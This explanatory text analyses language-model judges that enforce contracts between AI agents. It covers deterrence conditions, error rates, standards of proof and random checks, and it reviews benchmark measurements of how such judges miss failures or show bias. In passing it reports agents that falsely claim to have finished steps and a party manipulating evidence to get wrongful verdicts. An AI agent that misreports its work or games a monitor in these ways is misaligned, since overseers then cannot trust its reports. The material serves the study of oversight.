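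Even risk-neutral agents may refuse to sign if the money leaves the pair, for example when an outside party collects the fines. Two cooperating players then get −1 − *tf* each, which beats −2 only if *tf* is below 1. With *d* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.3, the transfer has to exceed 5 to deter defection, so each player would lose more than 1.5 on average to wrongful verdicts and be better off without the contract. In general, a contract whose fines leave the pair can both deter defection and be worth signing only if *d* is more than twice *f*. Hughes and colleagues had to guard against a similar problem when they trained agents with breakable contracts, because agents that were repeatedly penalized for their own random breaches would learn to stop offering contracts. Agents that perform reliably could learn the same thing from wrongful verdicts.

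If the money stays within the pair, each player gains when the judge finds the other in breach. Suppose Column could raise the chance of a wrongful verdict against Row from 0.1 to 0.3, perhaps by making Row's conduct look suspicious. Column would gain an average of 0.3 if the transfer were 1.5, and 2 if it were 10. Row would also have less reason to cooperate, because *d* − *f* would fall.

A heavy penalty for every breach also leaves an agent that has already committed a small breach with nothing more to lose by committing a large one. CT-Bench has this problem because a player that is one chip short under a compiled contract loses its whole score. Economists call the incentive to choose the less harmful of two violations "marginal deterrence". In Polinsky and Shavell's example, each gallon of waste dumped in a lake does $100 of harm. If the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500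 for five, a polluter still has a reason to stop at one.

Reducing the judge's errors avoids these side effects, but it costs money. In *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) study why greater accuracy is socially valuable and how it affects the best size and probability of a penalty. For a contract, better evidence is worth most when the agents cannot afford a larger transfer. Raising *d* − *f* from 0.6 to 0.7 would make compliance worthwhile under the 1.5 contract without requiring any agent to risk more.

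### Errors that make agents too careful

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent either keeps the contract or breaks it. Many contracts instead let an agent choose how close to come to a limit, and wrong verdicts can then lead it to move closer to the limit or further from it.

Suppose a contract limits a fisher to a catch of 10. The fisher could catch 15, each unit is worth 1 to it, and a breach verdict carries a penalty of 10. If the judge's scale is exact, the fisher takes 10. Now suppose the scale's reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A fisher that took exactly 10 would be found in breach half the time. It does best by taking about 8.3, which gives up 1.7 units that the contract allows but cuts the risk of a breach verdict to about 5%.

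A much less accurate scale has the opposite effect. If the standard deviation of its error is 10, taking less barely changes the risk of a breach verdict, so the fisher takes all 15. Errors near the limit therefore make the fisher too cautious when they are small and remove the deterrent when they are large.

Polinsky and Shavell attribute the general point about excessive precautions to a 1986 paper by Craswell and Calfee. Excessive caution could be easy to miss in a group of agents because it produces no breaches. A drafter could check for it by seeing whether the agents pass up gains the contract permits. Setting the test slightly above the contractual limit would reduce excessive caution, but the test would then miss small breaches.

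### How much evidence to demand

So far, we have treated *d* and *f* as fixed, but a judge can trade one against the other by demanding more or less evidence before it finds a breach. In *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, Kaplow (2015) treats the standard of proof as a threshold that the strength of the evidence must exceed before the judge imposes the penalty. Evidence is stronger the more likely a harmful act is to produce it compared with a harmless one.

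Suppose the judge can summarise the evidence in a single score. Scores are normally distributed with variance 1, and their mean is 0 for agents that complied and 2 for agents that breached. The two distributions overlap, so no threshold avoids both errors. The last column below shows a compliant agent's average loss from wrongful verdicts when the transfer is set at the minimum, before counting anything the agent receives.

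| Threshold | *d* | *f* | *d* − *f* | Minimum transfer | Average wrongful payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 2.10 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 2.10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.001 | 0.16 | 6.36 | 0.01 |

A threshold of 1 gives the largest difference between *d* and *f*, about 0.68. Scores above 1 are more common among agents that breached, and scores below 1 among those that complied. Raising the threshold above 1 therefore reduces *d* more than *f*, and lowering it below 1 increases *f* more than *d*. The 1.5 contract barely works at a threshold of 1 and fails at 0.5 or 1.5.

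Thresholds of 0 and 2 require the same transfer, but complying agents receive a wrongful verdict in half of all cases with the lower threshold and in about 2% with the higher one. If the agents can afford a transfer of 2.10, the higher threshold is better for them.

More generally, demanding stronger evidence and raising the transfer to match preserves deterrence while reducing the average wrongful payment. Economists found a related pattern in cartels, where firms that cannot see one another's conduct have to decide which market outcomes to punish. David Pearce explained in 1992 that punishing more outcomes less severely usually wastes some of the gains, because the wider set of outcomes has a "poorer ability to discriminate between good and bad behavior" (quoted in the blog post *Green Porter Model and APS1986*, 2010).

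The argument for rare and severe penalties weakens when agents are risk-averse or have little to pay with. It also relies on knowing how often extreme scores occur. At a threshold of 3, *f* is about one in 740, and a drafter would need thousands of cases of known compliance to estimate it. If the true rate were ten times that, the average wrongful payment would also be ten times as large.

Agents may also differ in what they gain by defecting. In Kaplow's analysis, lowering the threshold slightly deters some harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones, which he calls chilling. The benefit is the number of harmful acts deterred times the net gain from preventing each, and the loss is the number of harmless acts discouraged times the value of each. At the best threshold, these two amounts are equal for a small change in either direction. For contracts between agents, chilling would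 include refusing to sign and avoiding permitted conduct that resembles a breach.

### Why most breach verdicts can be wrong

The base rate, meaning the share of agents that breach, does not appear in the deterrence condition, but it determines how often a breach verdict is correct. Suppose 5% of 1,000 agents breach, and the judge has *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1.

| | Found in breach | Found to have complied |
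|---|---|---|
| 50 agents that breached | 40 | 10 |
| 950 agents that complied | 95 | 855 |

Only 40 of the 135 breach verdicts, or about 30%, are correct. If 1% of agents breached, only about 7% of breach verdicts would be correct. The judge would be just as good, but there would be fewer breaches to find.

The judge makes 105 errors, so its accuracy is 89.5%. A judge that cleared everybody would make only 50 errors and score 95%, but it would deter nobody. Kaplow makes a similar point about courts, where the surest way to minimise errors is to hear no cases. A single accuracy score therefore can't show whether a judge deters breaches. The drafter needs to know *d* and *f* separately, but such figures have been hard to obtain even for human courts. *Legal Error* (Schwartz, 1998) reported a lack of evidence on how often courts err and how their errors affect behaviour.

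Finding an agent in breach only when it more likely than not committed one can stop a contract from deterring defection. This rule may seem fairer, and it ordinarily minimises the number of errors, but the judge has to take the base rate into account. With a base rate of 5% and the normally distributed scores above, the judge would need a score of about 2.47 to find a breach. It would then catch only 32% of breaches, and the 1.5 contract would no longer deter defection.

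More agents would then defect, and the judge would lower its threshold in response. Their behaviour could settle with about 37% of agents in breach and a threshold of about 1.26, where agents would gain equally from defecting and cooperating. It could also settle with every agent in breach, because the judge would then find breach whatever the evidence and no agent would gain by cooperating. A judge that committed to a threshold of 1 from the start would have deterred every agent from defecting. Kaplow notes that a target based on the probability of guilt may not determine a single threshold, since the threshold changes behaviour, which in turn changes the probability.

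Base rates matter when the judge decides whether to allow an action that has not happened yet. Kaplow's examples include licences and the approval of new drugs. Systems that block an agent's tool call before it runs make the same kind of decision. Suppose a proposed refund has a 5% chance of being forbidden, a forbidden refund would lose $50, and blocking a proper one would cost $1. Blocking prevents an average loss of $2.50 at an average cost of $0.95, so it is worthwhile even though the refund is probably proper. When the judge instead sets a penalty to influence what agents do, the penalty's effect depends on how much their conduct changes the chance of paying it.

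### Punishment when everybody complies

If the contract deters every breach, then every breach verdict is wrong, and everyone who understands the contract knows it. The parties might therefore want to forgive each penalty, but if they did so routinely, breaches would go unpunished and the reason to comply would disappear.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study this problem in a cartel that enforces its own agreement. Each firm promises to keep its output low so that the price stays high. The firms see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price could mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak. Under the agreement, a sufficiently low price triggers a price war, in which every firm produces more for a while.

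In equilibrium, no firm cheats, and weak demand causes every price war. The firms still have to fight each one, because if they ignored low prices, a firm could secretly produce more and blame weak demand.

The same reasoning gives a minimum loss from this kind of punishment in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the players see a bad signal after 80% of rounds in which one of them defects and after 10% of rounds in which both cooperate. They can punish only by both defecting for a while, and each then loses an amount *L*. Defecting raises the chance of punishment by 0.7, so *L* must be at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43, to deter a gain of 1. Bad signals also follow 10% of cooperative rounds, so each player loses at least 0.14 per cooperative round on average, out of the 1 that cooperation adds.

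A fine paid to an outsider has the same minimum cost, *f*/(*d* − *f*). A transfer between the players avoids this cost, because one player gains what the other loses through a wrongful verdict. But a transfer requires a judge that can tell which player defected. A cartel that sees only the price can't direct the punishment at one firm, so all its members bear the cost.

### Checking only some cases

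Thorough judging can cost more than the contract is worth. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asks when two parties should pay to establish a fact that only one of them knows. One party has a random income and can reveal it to the other only through a costly check, which is always accurate. The contract specifies when to check and how much to pay in each case.

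Without a check, the payment cannot depend on income, because the informed party would always report whatever income let it pay least. The contract therefore sets a fixed payment for all unchecked cases. The informed party must also be willing to ask for a check when the contract calls for one, so the payment after a check plus the cost of checking must be less than the fixed payment. Townsend shows that, under his assumptions, the best contract of this kind checks only low incomes. This resembles a loan, on which the borrower pays a fixed amount unless it declares bankruptcy and opens its books.

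For example, suppose an agent harvests between 1 and 20 baskets a day, each number equally likely, and only the agent sees the harvest. It owes its partner 6 baskets a day. If it harvests 5 or fewer, it can ask for a check, which uses up 1 basket, and then give its partner whatever is left. An agent with 3 baskets prefers the check because it can't deliver 6, while an agent with 15 gains nothing by claiming to have 3 because the check would expose it. The judge examines only the 25% of days when the agent asks to deliver less, and the partner still gets something on bad days.

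Townsend also shows that checking at random can be better for both parties than a fixed rule about which incomes to check. Random checks can also deter breaches that nobody reports. If the judge examines a random share *a* of cases and never finds breach in the others, the deterrence condition becomes

*t* × *a* × (*d* − *f*) > 1,

where *d* and *f* now refer to the cases it examines. With *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and a transfer of 10, examining slightly more than one case in seven is enough. With a transfer of 1.5, the judge would have to examine more than 95% of cases, so random checking would save almost nothing.

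Polinsky and Shavell use the same trade-off to reduce enforcement costs. A $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection costs an offender the same on average as a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance, but the second policy needs far fewer checks. They conclude that if people are risk-neutral, the fine should be as high as possible and checks correspondingly rarer. If a contract followed this policy, agents that comply would lose the same amount on average to wrongful verdicts, but in rarer and larger payments. The limits on large transfers therefore also set a minimum number of cases that a judge must examine.

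Agents must also be unable to predict which cases the judge will examine. If the judge always inspected the river on Mondays, North could clean only on Mondays. The judge should choose cases after the agents have acted, which is possible only if the relevant records last long enough.

Column may have seen whether Row cooperated, even if it cannot prove it, and random checks make no use of this knowledge. The contract could use it by having the judge examine Row's conduct only if Column files a complaint and pays a fee. Suppose *t* = 1.5, *d* = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and the fee is 0.5. Column expects to win 1.2 if Row defected but only 0.15 if Row cooperated, so it files only if Row defected. Row then never faces a wrongful verdict for cooperating, and the minimum transfer falls from 1.43 to 1.25. If both players cooperate, neither pays a fee and the judge is not needed.

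Kaplow describes a related reform for courts, which is to add a filing fee and lower the standard of proof. If people who sue know more than the court does, this can reduce costs and discourage harmless conduct less, without weakening deterrence. It reverses the usual advice to demand more evidence when wrongful verdicts are a concern. Polinsky and Shavell's 1989 paper, *Legal Error, Litigation, and the Incentive to Obey the Law*, had already linked errors to the decision to sue.

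The fee must lie between *tf* and *td* to separate true claims from false ones. If Column can influence the evidence so that a false claim wins half the time, it expects to win 0.75 and will pay the 0.5 fee even when Row cooperated. A fee also doesn't deter breaches that the injured party never notices, so the judge would still need random checks.

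## How accurate language-model judges are

Researchers have measured how often language-model judges make mistakes, although rarely on contracts between agents. Most of the evidence comes from studies of two related tasks, interpreting legal texts and deciding whether an agent carried out an instruction. Some of these studies include enough detail to estimate *d* and *f*, and therefore how large a transfer a contract would need.

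A judge can make three kinds of mistake. Suppose North promised to remove four pieces of waste every day unless there was a storm, and it removed only two on a dry day after a storm.

- The judge can misread the contract, for example by taking the exception to cover the day after a storm.
- It can misread the evidence, for example by counting four commands in North's log without noticing that two of them failed.
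- It can read both correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. It might write that North removed two pieces on a dry day and still return "complied".

The verdict is wrong in all three cases, but clearer wording would help only with the first mistake and better records only with the second.

### Interpreting the words

Arbel and Hoffman (2024), in *Generative Interpretation*, argue that courts should use language models to interpret contracts because a model can cheaply estimate what the parties intended, show how ambiguous a term is, and suggest how to fill gaps. They see this as a middle path between keeping to the text, for low cost and predictability, and admitting outside evidence, for accuracy. Some courts have tried it. The American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered the installation of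 a trampoline (*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, 2026).

Tests of older models gave little support to this idea. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes that more than 1,300 people had already judged, and asked about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and others asked whether the model disagreed that the loss was covered. The model gave the same answer to all nine versions in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of model and dispute.

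That test is strict because a single slip counts as failure, and one version contains a double negative that confuses people too. GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine versions in 125 of the 138 disputes. With the plainest wording and a cut-off fitted to the human answers, it matched the majority of people in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". Purushothama and colleagues deliberately left out models trained to reason step by step, so their results are little evidence of how accurate current models are.

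Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, tested newer models on rules for counsellors in support dialogues. They worded each of 12 rules in four ways, grouped into two pairs, and the wordings in each pair had the same meaning. In one pair, the requirement was stated once plainly and once as a negation, such as "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". In the other, the same exception came before or after the requirement. Six inexpensive models gave different verdicts on the two wordings in a pair in 11–12% of cases when the rules were in English and 14–15% when they were in Korean.

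If two rules mean the same thing and receive different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. A 12% rate of differing verdicts therefore means that at least 6% of the verdicts were wrong. Some of the differences were random, since the models sometimes gave different verdicts on identical requests. Claude drafted the paired rules, and no person checked that they were equivalent.

Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, was much more consistent. On short constructed dialogues with English rules, it never changed its verdict between the plain and negated wordings, and changed it in 2.2% of cases when the exception's position changed. It also reasoned before answering, while the cheaper models had reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so Han and Kim do not attribute the consistency to the model alone. Sensitivity to wording also affects judgements of agents' conduct. *Are LLM Safety Judges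 Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that republished copyrighted health advice. The judge rated this safe under one wording of a policy and unsafe under another that put an exception for authorised sharing first.

### Predicting a hidden clause

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, who criticized Arbel and Hoffman, objected that no experiment could show whether a model's reading was correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman responded in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) by creating such a source. They hid one clause of a real contract from readers, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked the readers to predict the outcome from the rest of the text.

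Six language models from the first half of 2026 judged disputes over three contracts correctly 88% of the time, compared with 59% for lawyers and 55% for lay readers. Each contract had a hidden clause, and each dispute had four possible answers. In one dispute, a musician cancels a show after an injury, and his booking agency may or may not still earn its commission. Under the hidden clause, it does unless it was grossly negligent. The models correctly answered both the question about the outcome and a second question about the clause's details in 54% of cases, while people did so in about 26%.

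The models scored 87% on a further 119 contracts, but their accuracy depended on how conventional the hidden clause was. They were right 93.6% of the time when it followed the usual market or legal rule, and 59.8% of the time when it departed from that rule. All six models missed the same five contracts, and each of those clauses reversed a convention. (A language model sorted the clauses into conventional and unconventional, so the split is only approximate.)

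Agents in a game can agree to any terms they like, and many of those terms will have no basis in commercial convention. When such a contract has a gap, the 60% figure is probably the better guide to a judge's accuracy. Judging is easier when the contract states the disputed term than when the judge has to guess it.

### From precision and recall to *d* and *f*

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was an early large test of how well language models judge agents' conduct. It contains 1,302 records of language-model agents doing tasks on websites, such as buying the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. Six experts decided whether each agent had succeeded. Most of the 12 language-model judges received the agent's account of its reasoning and the final page, as a screenshot or a text outline.

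Lù and colleagues scored the judges by precision and recall. Precision is the share of records judged successful that really were successful. Recall is the share of successful records that the judge recognised. Their published percentages for one group of tasks, WebArena, correspond to these counts for a judge based on GPT-4o:

| | Judged successful | Judged failed |
|---|---|---|
| 119 successful records | 106 | 13 |
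| 191 failed records | 45 | 146 |

Precision is 106 out of 151, or 70%, and recall is 106 out of 119, or 89%. If success stands for compliance and failure for breach, recall equals 1 − *f*, so *f* is 0.11, and the detection rate *d* is 146 out of 191, or 0.76.

Precision corresponds to neither, because it also depends on how many agents failed. If 19 agents had failed instead of 191, the same judge's precision would have been about 96%. Precision also depends on which verdict counts as positive. With failure as the positive verdict, this judge's precision was 92%, because 146 of its 159 findings of failure were correct.

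Lù and colleagues treated precision as the main score because developers often use such judges to select good examples for training. Judges of contract compliance should be ranked differently. The next table adds the benchmark's original rule-based checks and WebJudge, a method that *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested with OpenAI's o4-mini. The last four columns are this reference's own calculations, and the minimum transfer is for the Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player gains 1 by defecting.

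| Judge on WebArena | Precision | Recall | *d* | *f* | *d* − *f* | Minimum transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70% | 89% | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 1.53 |
| Rule-based checks | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 2.23 |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 81% | 58% | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 2.02 |

The GPT-4o judge has the lowest precision of the three but would deter defection with the smallest transfer. The other two catch more failures, but they also reject almost half of the successful records.

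No language-model judge in *AgentRewardBench* exceeded 70% precision over all five groups of tasks. Many of the errors that Lù and colleagues describe are misreadings of the evidence. One agent put cereal in its basket without paying, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Another agent falsely claimed to have applied a search filter, and the judge accepted the claim. Side effects were even harder to judge. A GPT-4o mini judge that saw the text outline flagged 71% of the records with harmful side effects, but only 7% of its warnings were correct.

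### Long records and near misses

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on longer records. Human annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. A recording paired with its own instruction counts as a success, and a recording paired with the other instruction counts as a failure that looks finished. After review, the benchmark had 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median length of 121 steps.

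In one 115-step recording, someone draws a logo with a pentagon instead of the triangle the instruction asks for. The later steps recolour and export the drawing correctly, so a judge that looks mainly at the final steps could easily miss the mistake. When Qwen 3.6 27B saw the recordings without any instruction, it called 98.9% of both the successes and the failures successful. A judge therefore has to compare the record with the details of the instruction, because a general impression of finished work does not distinguish success from failure.

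The results below cover 528 items that three other models had often misjudged. Some judges received the whole record at once, while others used software tools to search it and open selected screenshots. Lù and colleagues report accuracy separately for successes and failures, which gives *f* and *d* directly.

| Judge | Access to the record | *d* | *f* | *d* − *f* | Minimum transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
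| GPT-5.5 | Tools | 0.900 | 0.282 | 0.618 | 1.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tools | 0.897 | 0.344 | 0.553 | 1.81 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Whole record | 0.615 | 0.062 | 0.553 | 1.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tools | 0.754 | 0.233 | 0.521 | 1.92 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Tools | 0.654 | 0.247 | 0.407 | 2.46 |
| GPT-5.5 | Whole record | 0.807 | 0.436 | 0.371 | 2.70 |

None of these judges is accurate enough for the 1.5 contract to work on the hard items. On the other 683 items, a contract judged by GPT-5.5 with tools would require a transfer of only 1.17. These models were all released by April 2026, and newer ones may do better.

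The main score in *AgentHorizon* is balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures. A judge that cleared everybody would score 50%. Balanced accuracy determines the minimum transfer, because *d* − *f* = (2 × balanced accuracy) − 1.

The score does not show who bears the cost of the errors. Gemini with tools and Qwen with the whole record both score close to 77.7%, but at the minimum transfer of 1.81, an agent that always complied would lose an average of 0.62 to wrongful verdicts under Gemini and 0.11 under Qwen. If the fines went to an outsider, the contract would not be worth signing with GPT-5.5 without tools as the judge, because its *d* is less than twice its *f*.

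Long records are harder to judge in ways that short tests do not reveal. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that a failure may be visible in only one screenshot out of many. Small error rates also add up over many steps. Suppose a judge checks each step separately and wrongly flags 3 in every 1,155 compliant steps, the same rate as the wrong approvals that Wyse and colleagues found in their short board game. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one step in about 27% of compliant 121-step records. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) notes that checking steps one at a time can also miss breaches that arise only from several steps combined.

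The recordings in AgentHorizon show people at work, and the failures are all near misses. Real agents also crash, repeat themselves and give false accounts of what they did. A judge might find a crash easier to detect than a near miss, and a false account harder, so *d* and *f* could be higher or lower for a contract between agents than in AgentHorizon.

### Judging conduct against a rule

Instructions mostly set goals for an agent, whereas contracts and company policies also prohibit some actions. *PROBE* (2026) reports a small test of a language-model judge on four such policies. Two of the paper's researchers labelled 208 possible violations and disagreed about only one. The judge found a violation in 159 of the other 207 cases, and its agreement with the researchers was close to chance. For such a judge, *d* is close to *f*, so no affordable transfer would deter a breach.

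The two researchers agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the policies were clear, but both had worked on the project and knew what the policies meant. The result shows how badly a particular judge can fail, but it doesn't establish how well the best current model would do. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) also found in *CompliBench* that leading commercial models struggled to detect guideline violations in conversations. A small model they trained for the task did better, including on types of business that weren't in its training data.

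A judge can read the policy and the record correctly and still give the wrong verdict if the record lacks a fact that decides the case. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies actions that look proper unless the judge knows such a fact about the organisation. For example, sending a document to a colleague may be a violation if she has moved to another department. The paper's system, Sentinel, looks up these facts and works out what the organisation's data would look like after the action. It reached 93% accuracy on 600 records from five models, measured against labels that people had reviewed.

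### Correct reasons with the wrong verdict

Han and Kim found a clear case of the third kind of mistake. A counsellor ended a conversation with a summary, as the rule required. When the rule was negated and in Korean, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the counsellor had summarised, but then returned "violated". It gave the right verdict when the rule was affirmative, and when the negated rule was in English. With this rule, 25 combinations of model and case changed verdict between the two Korean wordings but not between the English ones. In 23 of them, the verdict on the negated Korean rule differed from the other three.

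The model may have misread the rule, or it may have understood the rule and then reversed the answer. Either way, its account of the evidence was accurate, so a person who checked only that account would have found nothing wrong.

A judge can also be wrong about how much a fact matters. In *AgentHorizon*, Claude Opus 4.7 rejected a recording because a copy of some files was in the program's default folder instead of the folder the instruction named, but the reviewers counted the task as successful. In a contract, the same disagreement would be about whether a small departure is a breach, and the parties could settle it in advance by stating which departures matter.

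One way to reduce such errors is to have the model answer only factual questions, such as how many pieces North removed and whether there was a storm, and have a program work out the verdict from the answers. The program would not reverse a rule by accident, but a mistake in the answers could still make the verdict wrong. This method works only for terms that the parties can break down into such questions.

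### Human opinion and known answers

Most of these studies count a judge as correct if it agrees with people, who also make mistakes. When a second expert relabelled some of the AgentRewardBench records, the two experts agreed on 89.3% of them. A judge that agreed with the first expert equally often could still be better or worse than the second expert. People and models can also make the same mistake if both see the same incomplete record.

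If the rules leave a question open, a language model's agreement with human graders may show only that it shares the majority's preference. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers from the Thai bar examination. They all agreed where the grading rules settled the matter. Where the rules left it open, one examiner read them differently from the other two. Of the 26 models, 22 graded close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. A party that had signed a contract with a minority reading in mind would probably lose with any of these models as judge.

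Tests with known answers avoid part of this difficulty. Arbel and Hoffman knew what the hidden clause said, and Lù and colleagues knew that a swapped recording had been made for a different instruction. But a hidden clause shows only what the parties wrote, not whether somebody broke it. The successes in *AgentHorizon* still depended on reviewers, who excluded 327 of 850 candidates because they could not resolve their doubts. A judge of real contracts would have to deal with such doubtful cases.

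### What raises accuracy

*OpenComputer* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a program that directly inspected the software after an agent had finished. Both used the same checklist for 120 tasks. The table shows the result alongside other changes that researchers have measured. The fourth row uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between judges on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

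| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program replaces model judge | Verdicts that match people's | 95 of 120 | 113 of 120 |
| GPT-5.5 gets tools to search the record | Balanced accuracy, hard items | 68.6% | 80.9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B gets such tools | Balanced accuracy, hard items | 77.6% | 70.4% |
| Models give reasons before the verdict, English rules | Cohen's kappa between models | 0.71 | 0.78 |
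| Six models give an answer only if they all agree | Correct predictions of hidden clauses | 87% | 98% |

Both judges in the first row had a checklist, so that row shows the value of program checks, not of checklists. The model agreed with people on 92.2% of individual items but only 79% of whole tasks, because one wrong item can change the verdict. A contract with many terms would have the same problem. A judge that got each of ten terms right 92.2% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 44% of the time.

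Programs work well for terms that refer to something countable in the system's state, such as the number of items in a file, but they can be too rigid. The rule-based checks in AgentRewardBench recognised only 56% of successful records overall. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that named the park.

More evidence does not always help either. GPT-5.5 did better with access to tools and Qwen did worse, although the software around the models also changed and may have contributed. In AgentRewardBench, giving a GPT-4o mini judge the text outline of the final page along with the screenshot raised recall from 78% to 82% but lowered precision from 64.5% to 62.1%. The added evidence in Wu and Gong's study, by contrast, supplied the specific facts that a verdict depended on. Requesting more evidence is therefore most useful when the judge can name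 the missing fact.

In Han and Kim's study, asking models for reasons made them agree more often, and so did adding examples of compliance and violation to negated rules. But judges can agree on a wrong verdict, and the study had no human labels to check for this. The results better support a simpler remedy, writing terms affirmatively, because the odds that two models disagreed were 5.6 times as high for negated, conditional and exception clauses as for plain requirements.

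Researchers have done less direct testing of judges that are allowed to abstain. Sentinel can answer "clarify" instead of allowing or blocking an action, but its overall accuracy does not show how much this option contributes. The last row of the table is this reference's own calculation from Arbel and Hoffman's 119 contracts. All six models chose the right answer for 87 contracts and the same wrong answer for two. A judge that answered only when all six agreed would have decided 89 contracts, two of them wrongly, and left 30 undecided.

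Abstaining can also weaken deterrence. If no payment follows an undecided case, abstaining on a real breach lowers *d*, while abstaining instead of giving a wrongful verdict lowers *f*. The minimum transfer falls only if *f* drops by more than *d*. A judge that abstained mainly on well-hidden breaches would make hiding them more profitable, however accurate its other verdicts were.

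## Biased judges and parties that influence the verdict

A judge that errs at random sometimes wrongly fines one agent and sometimes the other, so over many games the wrongful payments between them roughly cancel. A biased judge's error rates differ systematically between the parties or between kinds of conduct, so its mistakes keep costing the same agent money. A single error rate for both agents does not show this pattern.

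### Equal error rates, unequal treatment

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a player gains 1 by defecting, and a player found in breach pays *t* to the other. In this reference's own example, one judge is harsh to agent 1 and lenient to agent 2, while another makes the same errors overall but spreads them evenly between the agents.

| | *d* | *f* | Transfer that deters defection |
|---|---|---|---|
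| Biased judge, agent 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Above 2 |
| Biased judge, agent 2 | 0.3 | 0 | Above 3.33 |
| Even-handed judge, either agent | 0.6 | 0.2 | Above 2.5 |

Under the even-handed judge, a transfer of 2.6 deters both agents from breaching. Each still pays the other an average of 0.52 for breaches it did not commit, but these payments cancel, so both agents average −1, compared with −2 without a contract.

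Under the biased judge, only a transfer above 3.33 deters agent 2. But if both agents cooperate, agent 1 pays 0.4*t* on average and gets nothing back, because this judge never wrongly finds agent 2 in breach. Agent 1 therefore expects −1 − 0.4*t*, which is worse than −2 if *t* is above 2.5. Any transfer large enough to deter agent 2 is too large for agent 1 to accept, so no single transfer works.

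If the agents know the bias, an up-front payment can get both to sign. With a transfer of 3.5, agent 1 expects −2.4 and agent 2 expects 0.4. Agent 1 will sign if agent 2 pays it at least 0.4 beforehand, and agent 2 will still sign if it pays up to 2.4. A payment of 1.4 would give each an average of −1. Since this payment doesn't depend on the verdict, it doesn't change either agent's incentive to cooperate. The agents could also set a different transfer for each agent. If agent 1 owed 2.1 for a breach and agent 2 owed 3.5, the contract would deter both from breaching, and agent 1 would expect −1.84 and sign without an up-front payment.

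Some biases move money between agents without weakening deterrence. Suppose a judge has *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1 for agent 1, but *d* = 0.73 and *f* = 0.03 for agent 2. Because *d* − *f* is 0.7 for both, any transfer above 1.43 deters both, but agent 1 loses an average of 0.07*t* per game to agent 2. Leniency weakens deterrence when it lowers *d* more than *f*, as it did for agent 2 in the first example.

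A judge can also be biased without preferring either party, because the parties may have promised different things and some violations are easier to detect than others. In the Minecraft contract, a program can easily check whether Gizmo transferred the 11 emeralds, but a judge might not notice Glitch taking a piece of iron. Gizmo would then face a higher *d* than Glitch even if the judge did not know which agent was which.

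### When the agents don't know whom the judge favours

Both repairs require knowing *d* and *f* for each agent. Suppose the agents know only that the judge favours one of them, and each thinks it has a 50% chance of being the favoured one. Each then expects *d* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.2, so a transfer of 2.6 works as it would under the even-handed judge.

The contract stops working once both agents learn which of them the judge favours. Agent 2 then expects to lose only 0.78 from a breach, less than the 1 it gains by defecting. Agent 1 expects a payoff of −2.04 even if both cooperate, so it will not sign again. If only agent 2 knows about the bias from the start, it can sign, defect and average 0.26, while agent 1 cooperates and averages −3.26. Agent 1 could ask for compensation in advance, but an agent facing an even-handed judge could also complain of bias.

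The verdicts alone may not be enough to tell whether a judge is biased. If a judge finds agent 1 in breach in 40% of games and agent 2 in none, the judge may be biased against agent 1, or agent 1 may really break more promises. To find out which, someone has to keep the conduct the same and change either the judge or the names of the parties.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) faced the same difficulty when they tested whether language-model judges favour models from their own family. They used four families released in 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgements. No judge assessed its own answers.

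Awuni and colleagues measured a judge's bias toward its own model family by comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers. Comparing one judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes the judge's preference with the quality of the answers. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 percentage points and the Yi judge had almost none, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

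| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
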